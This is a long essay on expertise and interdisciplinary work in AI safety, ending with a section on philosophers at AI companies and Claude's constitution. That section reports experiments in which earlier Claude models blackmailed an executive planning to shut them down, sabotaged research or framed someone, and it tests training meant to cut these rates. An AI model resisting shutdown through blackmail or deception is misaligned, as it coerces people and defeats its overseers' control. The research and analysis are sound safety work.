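It also mattered who did the marking. Two social scientists with no connection to the subject gave every group between 17 and 20, so they could not tell the experts from anyone else. Perlman, in *The Value of Interactional Expertise*, regards this as a basic limitation of the concept, since laypeople can judge someone only by whether specialists seem to accept them. A manager therefore can't tell from a conversation whether an employee is fluent in law or biology.

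By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and his fluency was fading. One question was why a proposed detector should go underground. He thought the physicists had all got it wrong, because he remembered that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted answer a decade earlier, but physicists now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. He could correct such mistakes with a phone call, but losing touch with the people was worse. When physicists detected the first gravitational wave that September, he saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and he often could not tell how seriously to take what the others wrote.

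### A test for a policy analyst

Suppose a policy analyst has sat in on an evaluation team's meetings for eight months and now wants to speak for the team in government. The 2015 test is a good model for checking whether the analyst is ready, because it can show where the analyst's understanding fails, while the original game mainly shows whether the analyst was identified as an outsider.

An evaluator who has never met the analyst writes eight questions that require judgement but no code or arithmetic. Eight people answer them: the analyst, three evaluators, two machine learning researchers who do other work, and two policy colleagues who have read the same reports as the analyst. They work without internet access so that a chatbot can't answer for them. An assistant corrects the spelling, trims the answers to similar lengths and shuffles all 64. Four other evaluators mark them one at a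 time, which would take a little over two hours at two minutes each. Arsal and colleagues also used a fixed question and separate answers in their version of the game, because a judge who asks easy questions or compares two weak answers may misjudge the pretender.

One question might be, "A model fails nearly every task in a test of its hacking ability. What would convince you that it can't do them?" An evaluator would want to read the records of the failed attempts to see whether the software tools didn't work, the model ran out of time, or it refused to try. A weak answer would be to ask for more tasks or a larger sample. That is sensible statistics, but it would show that the analyst thinks of a score as a fact about the model alone, when it also depends on how people set up the test.

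Another question might be: "Name a published test that companies still cite but your colleagues no longer trust. Why did they stop trusting it?" This is the Weber problem again. A weak answer would repeat the limitations listed in the test's own paper, which anyone on the third rung could find. A better answer would report what evaluators tell each other, for example that the answers have leaked into training data or that half of the hardest questions have the wrong answer marked as correct.

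If the analyst scores close to the evaluators and well above the policy colleagues, they have probably learned something from the meetings that they didn't learn from the reports. A middling score needn't disqualify them. Collins and Evans suggest asking what kinds of question a person fails, and whether those failures undermine the work they need the expertise for. An analyst who can't say which tests evaluators distrust shouldn't summarise the evidence for a minister, but might still be able to arrange a useful meeting.

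### Disputes over the concept

*On interactional expertise* (Selinger and Mix, 2004) argues that Collins misunderstands the role of the body. The dispute grew out of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim that computers could not be intelligent without bodies like ours. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, cited Madeleine as a counterexample, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. Dreyfus and Selinger answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, so her case didn't show that language doesn't need one.

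Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, replies by distinguishing a community from its members. A community's language depends on its speakers' bodies, but an individual can learn the language without having such a body. He has also imagined a lion cub that can speak and grows up among people. A community of lions would not talk about chairs as we do, because lions' knees don't bend as ours do, but this cub could learn to.

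Collins and Evans's boldest claim was that talk alone could make someone indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that used only language. They now think this needs modifying slightly, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops, and they admit that Sacks's account of Madeleine is not reliable evidence. Their reply is convincing for most professional work, where the shape of one's body matters little. They leave open how much faster people learn if they also do some of the work, so having the policy analyst run one simple evaluation would be a sensible precaution.

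Selinger and Mix also complain that Collins treats activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent, which could make the concept less valuable. Collins and Evans still put sociologists and high-level journalists in a single category, "special" interactional experts. But they say that this expertise comes in different strengths, and that anyone who claims it should state how long they have spent with the specialists, whether a year or two or a decade. This answers part of the complaint, but it does not distinguish a journalist who wants a story from an activist who wants a policy changed if both have spent equally long with the scientists.

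Plaisance and Kennedy worry instead that the Imitation Game will exclude people who deserve a hearing. In the early years of AIDS, activists learned the language of medical research and persuaded scientists to change how they tested drugs. Researchers had assumed they must show a drug was safe before patients could have it. The activists pointed out that for people with a fatal disease and no other treatment, even a drug with severe side effects might be better than none. Their criticisms and their way of speaking might have revealed them as outsiders in an Imitation Game. Plaisance and Kennedy would rather ask whether someone can "interact interestingly" with specialists, since part of an outsider's value comes from not sounding like a specialist.

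Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game, and that most of their experiments compare groups. They also fear a diluted version of the concept, which they call "interactional expertise lite". Their example is parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents cared deeply and had strong opinions about the science, but did not know which papers specialists took seriously. Collins and Evans want a definition that would exclude them from the technical debate, and doubt that "interacting interestingly" would do so.

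The two sides are partly answering different questions. Plaisance and Kennedy also expect interactional experts to learn a field's language by immersion, so they would not admit everyone with an opinion. But a test of whether someone understands a field is a poor way to decide who may speak. The scientists should have listened to the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who knew about sheep but would have failed a test on radiation physics.

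A 2008 review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's book on expertise raises a problem that matters more for AI safety. The reviewer thinks the book's account works when one specialty is clearly relevant but less well when several compete, and that it gives no guidance on how much interactional expertise is enough.

### Five French expert panels

Two French research institutes, INSERM for health and INRA for agriculture, set up expert panels to advise public authorities, and several specialties compete on these panels. Each panel reviews the published research on a question, and its managers have to hold conversations with experts in disciplines they don't practise. Five panels that reported between 2007 and 2011 covered stress at work, eating habits, fruit and vegetables, harm reduction for drug users, and pain in animals. Seven managers and three scientists who led panels later gave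 interviews about them, and 46 of the 119 panel members answered a questionnaire.

The members described two main obstacles. They disagreed about what key terms meant and how much evidence was needed to show an effect, and the stress panel could not even agree on how to define the risks. Some members also avoided taking a public position because they feared political reactions or pressure from interest groups.

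Managers could prevent some of this by choosing members well. They looked for competence, willingness to work and an open mind, and tried to include rival schools of thought as well as different disciplines. The panel on animal pain began mostly with experts in animal husbandry. Research from the cognitive sciences came in so late that the panel could not finish the resulting debate.

To get disagreements into the open, managers had each expert present the research in their own field and take questions from the others. They gave everyone a common framework for analysing studies, and asked why experts had left certain papers out. They also wrote a draft summary, which the experts criticised freely, partly because the managers had less prestige. When members of one panel relied on their impression that people now snack instead of eating meals, the managers insisted on published evidence. Sociologists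 had found that about 90 per cent of French people still ate three meals a day.

Managers sometimes needed more pressure to end a debate. They brought in respected outsiders to read disputed passages, and when an expert threatened to resign after eighteen months, one manager said that resigning would look bad. If nothing worked, they printed both views. This is more honest than frightening someone into staying, because readers of the report can't tell whether an expert agreed or feared for their reputation.

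Most of the managers learned these methods by trial and error over several panels. This is only weak evidence against Collins and Evans's view that interactional expertise requires long immersion in one field, because nearly all the managers had scientific training in their institute's broad area and nobody tested them with an Imitation Game. They may have become skilled at getting specialists to explain themselves to each other without becoming fluent in any of the specialties, though most of the evidence is their own account of what worked. For an AI safety panel with lawyers, economists and engineers, that skill may still be more attainable than fluency in three fields, provided that the panel members can spot a bad technical argument.

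## Deciding who sets the questions

Becoming fluent in another field does not give someone a say in what its researchers work on. Collins could argue with Barish about power recycling but accepted that the decision was Barish's. Likewise, a psychologist at an AI company may learn to talk like an evaluator and still spend years testing whatever the evaluators have chosen.

### Three modes

In 2008 three social scientists, Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys, divided interdisciplinary work into three modes: integrative-synthesis, subordination-service and agonistic-antagonistic. They drew their cases from environmental research, art made with scientists, and ethnography (studying people by spending time among them) in the IT industry. Vienni-Baptista, Fletcher and Lyall (2023), in *Foundations of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research*, note that the subordination-service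 mode has particularly influenced critics of collaboration between natural and social scientists.

Suppose a company finds that nurses who use its medical chatbot often accept wrong answers, and it asks a psychologist for help. In the service mode, the engineers have already decided to add a warning and ask which of three wordings gets nurses to check the most answers. The psychologist tests them on 600 nurses and reports that the second works best. In the agonistic mode, the psychologist objects that a nurse with four minutes per patient can't check an answer whatever the warning says. Both sides then have to defend their claims, the engineers that a warning can help and the psychologist that nurses have too little time. In a synthesis, the two sides would merge their methods, perhaps into a new way of measuring reliance on AI, and eventually teach it to students who were neither engineers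 nor psychologists.

Synthesis suits a lasting problem that neither field can handle alone. Julie Thompson Klein, in a chapter that Vienni-Baptista and colleagues reprint, mentions social psychology and political sociology as hybrid disciplines that grew out of attempts to integrate the social sciences between the world wars. Such hybrids appeared only occasionally, and the traditional academic structures survived. Successful synthesis may also leave nobody to point out what a joint measure of reliance misses, because the psychologists will have adopted it.

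The service mode works well when the question is already clear. It need not be coercive, as an enforced trading zone is, but it can waste much of what the supplying field knows. In the 1980s, software engineers turned to social scientists because company IT systems were poorly suited to how people worked together. *Designing technology, developing theory* (Schubert and Kolb, 2020) recounts complaints that engineers treated ethnography as a source of "touchy-feely" data or a few "implications for design", and ignored its analysis of how people cooperate. *Consuming Anthropology*, an essay on anthropologists in American industry, describes a similar assumption, that an academic discipline must change before business can use it.

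The agonistic mode is for cases where researchers may be asking the wrong question. It can fail because the arguments never end, or because the people with the least security suffer the consequences. A doctoral student who tells a laboratory that it has framed its problem badly risks more than a professor who says the same thing.

### The 2019 call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) to find help with a problem in machine learning. They wanted to train AI systems on human judgements, but people are biased and often know too little to judge well. One possible remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Debate can help the judge reach answers they could not have found alone if honesty is the winning strategy,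 but it rewards the system that lies better if the judge is too easily fooled.

AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play their parts. The work would then be a social science experiment that required no knowledge of machine learning. They had already tried it informally. In one game, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only one pixel from each. The honest debater usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie that quickly. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. Irving and Askell wanted people who knew how to design better experiments.

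They listed seven questions. They wanted to know how well people judge debates without training, whether one can identify good judges, whether the skill carries over between subjects, and whether training improves it. They also asked which questions people answer best, which rules make debates easier to judge, and whether groups do better than individuals.

All seven take for granted that AI systems should use people's judgements to learn what people want. Irving and Askell also described their goal as engineering, so experimenters could exclude participants who gave poor data. A sociologist might find those participants the most interesting. They mostly discussed the values of one person at a time, because even that was hard. A political scientist would probably have started with disagreements between people.

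Irving and Askell wanted more than services, though. They admitted that they knew too little outside machine learning to specify all the experiments, and invited social scientists to talk to them. They also said that a negative result would be valuable, because it would leave more time to try other methods. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, published under the same title, they added that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers. Such hiring fits the Cardiff sociologists' advice to absorb expertise that the buyer can't specify in advance. Social scientists could have shown that debate doesn't work, but nothing on the list was about whether the engineers had chosen the right problem.

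Other people understood the call differently. The published introduction to a 2018 talk by Askell presents social scientists simply as the people best qualified to provide data about human preferences. Many readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, took the paper's title to mean that AI safety needed social scientists of every kind. A computational cognitive scientist who fitted the job description later objected that the paper called for only a few researchers with doctorates who could program and had run many experiments on people. The scientist guessed that there were at most two such jobs a year. The work also didn't appeal to them, because they had gone into psychology to understand people and copying AI experiments with human players would not do that. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that setting the questions in advance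 can put off people who would have asked different ones.

Language models can now debate fluently, so the original reason for using human debaters has gone. The questions about the human judge remain.

### Who does research with people

Researchers in AI safety and ethics still do less research with people than they would like, according to *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026. It reports interviews with 17 researchers and a survey of 93: 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI together with its social setting, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on normative questions, such as philosophers.

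Respondents rated barriers from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Doubts about whether such research is useful averaged only 1.2. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Career harm averaged only 0.93, but it mattered a great deal to some people. One doctoral student was slipping social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research to a supervisor who cared about benchmarks. A theorist avoided human studies, fearing that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

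Technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines and favoured human methods less strongly than researchers who study AI's social setting. Many interviewees preferred "uplift" studies, randomised trials of how much AI increases people's abilities. These studies involve people but produce the kind of number that machine learning researchers are used to. Whoever controls the resources can therefore influence the form of the answer as well as the choice of question.

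One interviewee said that AI safety had not yet matured into a field that accepts human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the technical researchers' answers. The sample probably makes the field look more sympathetic to human studies than it is. Most respondents were recruited from a conference on safe and ethical AI, the interviewees had volunteered, and everyone on the research team had done research with people.

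Requiring every evaluation to include human participants might make matters worse. The team warns of "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to make a study look valid without designing it well enough to answer its question. Researchers would then be using participants to study a question that nobody had reconsidered.

### Making a problem together

*Making problems* (Moats, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) describes a project whose members kept changing its question because they disagreed. It began in spring 2020, when the sociologist David Moats received a small grant to work with Leiden University specialists in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. An anthropologist soon joined, and later a philosopher of technology. They wanted to map research on AI ethics.

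Moats first proposed looking for unequal collaborations between disciplines. His colleagues pointed out that AI ethics might involve little collaboration, since a computer scientist can think about ethics without meeting a philosopher. The group decided to ask instead in what ways disciplines mix.

Then they had to choose which papers to count. A search for "artificial intelligence" together with words beginning "ethic" found only 1,287 papers from 2000 to 2019. After some argument, they drew up longer lists of terms and scored each term by how central it seemed, such as 5 for "ethics" and 2 for "privacy". They kept the 5,455 papers that scored at least 5 on both the AI list and the ethics list. They learned from the argument that any search favours some disciplines over others, so they began asking how to respect different ideas of what the field is.

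Another disagreement began when Moats said he couldn't make a map of these papers that "worked". Ludo Waltman, one of the scientometricians, asked what he meant. Moats had studied quarrels on social media and wanted to see distinct camps. Waltman joked that Moats seemed to be looking for controversy. Tjitske Holtrop, an anthropologist who would not normally have gone to such a technical meeting, asked whether Waltman was looking for harmony. The group decided to use the maps to start conversations instead of treating them as the truth about the field.

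Two focus groups of researchers and practitioners saw the maps and complained about what was missing. One participant had given up on a discussion when a social scientist refused to define the terms, and another replied that leaving them unclear could be productive. By the end, the project's aim had changed from describing how disciplines mix to provoking useful confrontations between them.

Moats and colleagues conclude that teams should sometimes provoke disagreements. They advise funders to value this work, to accept that a project may end up with a different problem from the one it started with, and not to promote a shared terminology. Their evidence is their own recollection of one friendly project, which they analysed partly to test a philosopher's theory that such disagreements produce new problems. They also had the unusual advantages of trusting one another, knowing enough about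 data to argue over the same maps, and mostly working part-time without deadlines. A team that has only days to decide whether to release a model can't redefine its task four times, but it could still invite everyone to the technical meetings.

### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

Disagreement over which questions to study also divides whole communities. Researchers in AI ethics have mostly studied injustice and harms that are already happening, while those in AI safety have mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways of handling the split.

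Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions, but it often descends into personal attacks that drive newcomers away. Disengagement means avoiding the dispute, for example by telling everyone to get on with the technical work. This prevents open conflict but leaves caricatures unchallenged, such as the idea that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides attend the same conference but sit on separate panels, or one side works on fairness and the other on alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people want, so there may be no one responsible for problems that involve both.

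Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, which means mapping the disagreements, including the unresolvable ones, and cooperating where possible. The two sides might hold adversarial workshops, or attack the same AI system together to find its faults. They would define problems where ethics and safety risks interact, and jointly design evaluations, standards or governance proposals. This is close to the agonistic mode, but also aims to produce something both sides can use. Benchmarks would be a good place to start, because both sides already worry that many are unreliable. Safety researchers could check whether a test measures dangerous abilities properly, and ethics researchers could check whether it treats different groups fairly.

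Bridging has its own risks. Ethics and safety researchers may use the same word for different questions. Both study explanations of AI systems, but ethics researchers often want explanations that someone affected by a decision could act on, while safety researchers more often want to understand and control a model's inner workings. A joint project on "explainability" could therefore be two separate projects sharing a budget. Bridging may also draw money away from problems that only one side studies, such as the use of algorithms to manage workers or AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It can also be superficial. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* felt this had happened at a conference meant for both sides.

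Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging is not always feasible or desirable. They propose bridging only problems, not communities or moral outlooks, and expect shared problems to bring people together later. Their comparison of 3,550 papers found seven prominent categories of risk that both sides address. But one person sorted the papers using only titles and abstracts, which is enough to find common topics but not to tell whether the two sides would agree on what to ask about them.

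### When to serve and when to argue

The service mode makes most sense when somebody has to act on the answer soon. If a regulator wants to know by June whether a warning makes nurses check more answers, a psychologist who reopens the question of what nurses need may have nothing to report in time. A fixed question also makes clear that the company is responsible for choosing it and the psychologist for answering it properly. The company can use the result at once because it asked for something it knew how to use.

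Arguing openly over the question is worth the trouble when the question is wrong. Researchers in explainable AI built methods assuming that people would work better with a model if they could see how it reached its answers. Later studies with real users found that explanations could make people rely on a model too much and make worse decisions. A psychologist who only tested which of three explanations users found clearest could have given a correct answer that did harm. Questions can also change without anyone noticing. Moats and colleagues give the example of a project to improve access to government services that turns into one to maximise clicks on a web page.

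Letting disciplines contest each other's questions can take a lot of time and money, even when it goes well. Schubert and Kolb, a sociologist and a computer scientist, worked with neurosurgeons on a way to display patients' data on a model of the body. They wanted each discipline to learn something of its own from the project, without merging with or serving another. Their research programme had up to twelve years of funding, which few AI safety projects can expect. Even so, they found such work hard to "sell" to computer graphics researchers, who expected numerical benchmarks.

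The two modes can alternate. The question is easy to change before anyone has recruited participants and much harder to change afterwards, so it makes sense to argue about it first, then fix it for a set period and agree on what would reopen it. For example, the company and the psychologist might agree to reconsider the question if fewer than one nurse in ten checks an answer even with the best warning.

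### Signs of the real mode

A project's description of itself is poor evidence of who sets its questions, because hardly any project describes one partner as serving another. Schubert and Kolb borrow four better indicators from earlier research on collaboration: the project's timeline, who initiated it, how people take part, and the details of their involvement. In practice, a participant might look for the following signs.

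| | Service | Agonistic | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the outside field joins | After others have chosen the question and the measure | While both are still open | Early enough to develop the methods jointly |
| Which meetings its members attend | Those about their own task | Those about other people's tasks too | The same ones as everybody else |
| What an unwelcome result changes | Only what the customer decides to change | The question, or at least the case for it | The shared method |
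| What the outside field gains | Payment, data or a paper on the customer's question | A new problem or idea of its own | Members of a new field |

Another check is to compare the first written version of the question with the current one. If the wording changed because the outside field objected, the contest is real. If people argue in meetings but the wording never changes, the project is probably still in the service mode. Suppose the psychologist explained in the second week that nurses have no time to check answers, but six months later the company is still asking which warning works best. The psychologist is then providing a service, even if the contract lists them as a partner.

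## Bringing philosophers into AI companies

AI companies now employ philosophers to help decide how a model should behave. This work seems to involve posing a question more than answering one. The philosophers' influence depends on where in the company they work and on what the engineers do with their arguments.

### Who works where

Daily Nous's *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), on a philosophy news site, lists Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein, Jackson Kernion and Amanda Askell at Anthropic. Askell co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists while at OpenAI. In July 2026 the site added that Harvey Lederman was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character" while on leave from the University of Texas and still teaching at New York University. At Google DeepMind it lists Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Arianna Manzini, Julia Haas and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who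 co-wrote the proposal for critical bridging between AI ethics and AI safety. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* also lists Henry Shevlin at DeepMind. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

An outsider can learn little about someone's daily work from their philosophy degree. Readers of Daily Nous also named Lisa Miracchi Titus, formerly a tenured professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who works on AI policy at Meta, and Heather Whitney, a lawyer at Anthropic who did most of a philosophy doctorate. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, recalled a year at Cycorp, the company of Douglas Lenat, who had argued with Dreyfus about Madeleine. Cycorp hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" to express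 common sense in logical notation. According to O'Keefe, the company really cared about their ability to put statements and chains of reasoning into logic. This was referred expertise, but it gave them no particular say in the machine's purpose.

Consultants have a different job. Samuel Elgin gives a company's model a moral dilemma, asks what people ought to do and why, and presses it on the weak points in its argument. Elgin then writes a report on what went well and badly. Elgin says the programming is "completely beyond me", and the company wants only an assessment of the arguments. This is the service mode, and the consultant may never learn whether a report changed anything. According to The Week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing rules for ChatGPT. If the number is right, most of them were probably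 consultants of some kind.

Companies also ask outsiders to review drafts. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that the acknowledgements in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models list fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Reviewers can object to a passage, but the company's authors decide whether to change it.

### One passage of Claude's constitution

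The constitution describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It became public by accident in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote parts of many sections and helped revise it. Carlsmith had already written *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay on how to control an advanced AI's motives well enough that it would not go rogue even if it had a real chance to.

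*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly favours training the model to use judgement rather than giving it clear rules, though it keeps a few absolute ones. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and leave less room for manipulation, but they can't anticipate every situation.

Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when somebody discusses an emotional topic, which is sometimes bad advice. They fear that if Anthropic trained the model to follow the rule anyway, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and then behave accordingly in situations that have nothing to do with emotions. The argument includes an ethical claim, that good conduct requires caring about people, which a philosopher can defend by reasoning alone. It also includes a prediction about machine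 learning, that narrow training can change a model's whole character, which has to be tested with experiments.

Anthropic's researchers have described how they turn sections of the constitution into training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had a Claude model do most of the writing. With the passage on professional help and an invented case, the process would go roughly like this:

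1. Claude makes up a person with a difficult problem. A care-home worker is grieving for a resident and wants to take home some of the resident's letters, which the home's rules forbid. She mentions that she already sees a counsellor.
2. Claude reviews the problem and makes it more realistic.
3. Claude drafts a reply, under instructions to follow the constitution. The draft tells her to talk to a professional about her grief.
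4. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the reply. The new version asks about the resident, explains that relatives may want the letters, and suggests asking the manager whether she may keep one.
5. Engineers train a model on many such conversations and test how it behaves.

The argument can fail to influence a model at several points. The other authors may reject it, or it may stay in the text but apply to too few models, since the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models and not all of its specialised ones. The training examples may be poor. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good examples with an automated scorer that Anthropic used in ordinary training, and it did worse than a simple check that the model had behaved properly. They think the scorer was poor at recognising good behaviour in such cases. Other training can also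 teach the model the opposite lesson. If engineers reward a model for finishing tasks by any means, a well-written passage about honesty may make little difference.

### Upstream research at Google DeepMind

Philosophers whose research is further from training influence models less directly. Gabriel has argued that people disagree too deeply about morality for developers to seek the one true set of principles, and that they should instead look for principles people could accept as fair despite disagreeing. Haas has worked on how to tell whether a model can reason well about morality or merely produces acceptable answers. Neither line of work specifies what a particular model should say.

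Suppose such a researcher designs a test from pairs of stories. In one pair, a friend asks you to return a borrowed ladder, and in the second story the friend is also drunk and wants to climb onto the roof. A model that understands promises should change its answer. In another pair, only the friend's name changes, so the answer should stay the same. For the test to affect a model, a training team has to adopt it, find out why the model fails, make new training data or change the rewards, and check that the improvement lasts.

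The work may go no further than the published paper if no training team reads it. A team may also run the test only to report a score, or receive it a month too late to change the model. It may also train on the ladder stories, which would raise the score without improving the model's reasoning. Upstream researchers therefore need someone on the training team who has agreed in advance to try what they produce.

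The position close to training has the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that builds training data and also tries to work out and implement an ideal persona for Claude. A philosopher working with such a team can see a bad answer one day and rewrite the sentence that caused it the next. But the team has already decided that Claude will exist and that people will pay to use it. Askell and colleagues say the company is making a "calculated bet" by building a technology it considers dangerous, because powerful AI is probably coming anyway and it is better to have safety-focused companies at the front. A researcher further from training has more freedom to ask whether that is a good bet, and can publish an argument that other companies use too.

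### Whether the text changes the model

Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working for a company learns that an executive is about to shut it down and finds emails about his affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers suspect that a model in this position treats the situation as a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

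Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and averaged their results on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included the published scenario.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaved in |
|---|---|---|
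| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good reasons for behaving well | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because advising a care-home worker about letters is very different from deciding whether to blackmail Kyle. The model in that row also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites its reply to fit the constitution, the rate rose from 1% to 19%.

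In a separate experiment, they trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in an awkward conversation, and none was specifically about blackmail. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning did not undo such gains. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that the training did more than teach them to recite it. But their answers about what Claude thinks still differed from their answers about what they themselves think.

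OpenAI got less encouraging results from a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies did about equally well on most tests, though the one trained on documents about good behaviour did better on blackmail. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence, all three had about the same average scores.

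The experiments differ too much for one to refute the other. OpenAI used invented scenarios from an earlier study, while Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted Claude to have. OpenAI also deliberately left out the safety training that Anthropic's documents were supposed to support. Still, OpenAI's result is a good reason to doubt that just any large collection of morally improving stories will be enough.

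Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was also more cautious than Kutasov and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also seen this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues claim that some kinds of training generalise better than others, while Lindsey thinks good generalisation is still far from normal.

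Another difficulty, which Lindsey raises, is that newer models are better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. The ethical reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues praise is the explanation a model gives to the user, with its longer private reasoning turned off. A model could learn to give Kyle an excellent explanation of why blackmail is wrong even if that explanation isn't what stopped it from blackmailing him.

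### The text and its authors

None of these experiments measures the value of having a philosopher write the text, because Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training data rather than kinds of author. The experiments also don't fully isolate the effect of the text, because leaving out the rewriting step removes both the constitution and a second draft. Claude might have improved many of its replies if it had only been told to try again. The researchers also admit that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well as theirs.

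Anthropic could test this fairly cheaply. Philosophers, experienced social workers and a Claude model given a one-page brief could each write a constitution of the same length, and Anthropic could put all three through the same process. A fourth group of conversations could get a second draft without a constitution. People would then judge the models' answers without knowing which text had produced which model. Three million tokens is a small amount of training data, so the main expense would be the writing.

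The choice of test would matter a great deal. A constitution written by an intelligent engineer might do just as well on easy questions, such as whether blackmail is wrong. Philosophers ought to be more useful where good principles conflict. For example, Askell and colleagues want Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical judgements for now, even when it is confident that it is right. They argue that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model, and that a good person in its position would therefore accept being checked. An engineer might have written the same rule, but a model that had learned only the rule might not know what to do when two people both claimed the authority to check it. A test would have to include such cases to show what the argument had added.

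Askell is an author of both the constitution and *Teaching Claude Why*. Her dual role makes sense because she knows what the constitution was meant to achieve, but it is also a reason for someone else to choose the tests.

### Ethics-washing and access

Critics mainly accuse AI companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. The Week, summarising an article by Joel Khalili in Wired, explains that such hiring can suggest both that a company takes safety seriously and that its models are advanced enough to deserve serious people's attention. Some fear that philosophical research is becoming part of the companies' marketing. Even philosophers who can work freely answer to investors, and someone paid by an AI company may be reluctant to conclude that it should sell less AI. The Week also cites Lila Shroff's report in The Atlantic that some experts worry AI's pace and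 incentives will produce a rush of poor philosophy.

The usual reply, which predates the current companies, is that people do better work when they can see the models and take part in decisions. Gorman and colleagues quote the philosopher Davis Baird, who told a US Senate committee in 2003 that ethicists "need to go into the lab to understand what's possible". They give several examples of people who did. Erik Fisher, a humanist in an engineering laboratory, asked a researcher how he made his decisions. The researcher began to consider alternatives and replaced a key compound, which improved the yield and left less dirt in the instruments. Shannon Conley, the political scientist who learned to copy DNA in Vancouver, asked laboratory members about their habit of taking and analysing each other's blood. They had only an unspoken understanding about it and quickly drew up explicit rules.

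Neither change would have been likely if Fisher and Conley had stayed in their own departments and written papers. But Gorman and colleagues present the general benefits of embedding only as hypotheses, partly because people tend to remember their own role in such projects too favorably. They suggest that visitors keep diaries and charts of who proposed what and what happened next.

Their cases also differ from a job at an AI company in ways that favour the critics. Conley and Antonio Calleja-López, a philosophy student who joined a nanotechnology laboratory, belonged to a research programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, so they were visitors to the laboratories, not employees. Conley's project in Vancouver lasted three months. By then her name and photograph were on the laboratory door, and she was aware of the risk of "going native", or losing the ability to step back from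 the group. A philosopher with a permanent job, colleagues they like and a product to release faces that risk for years.

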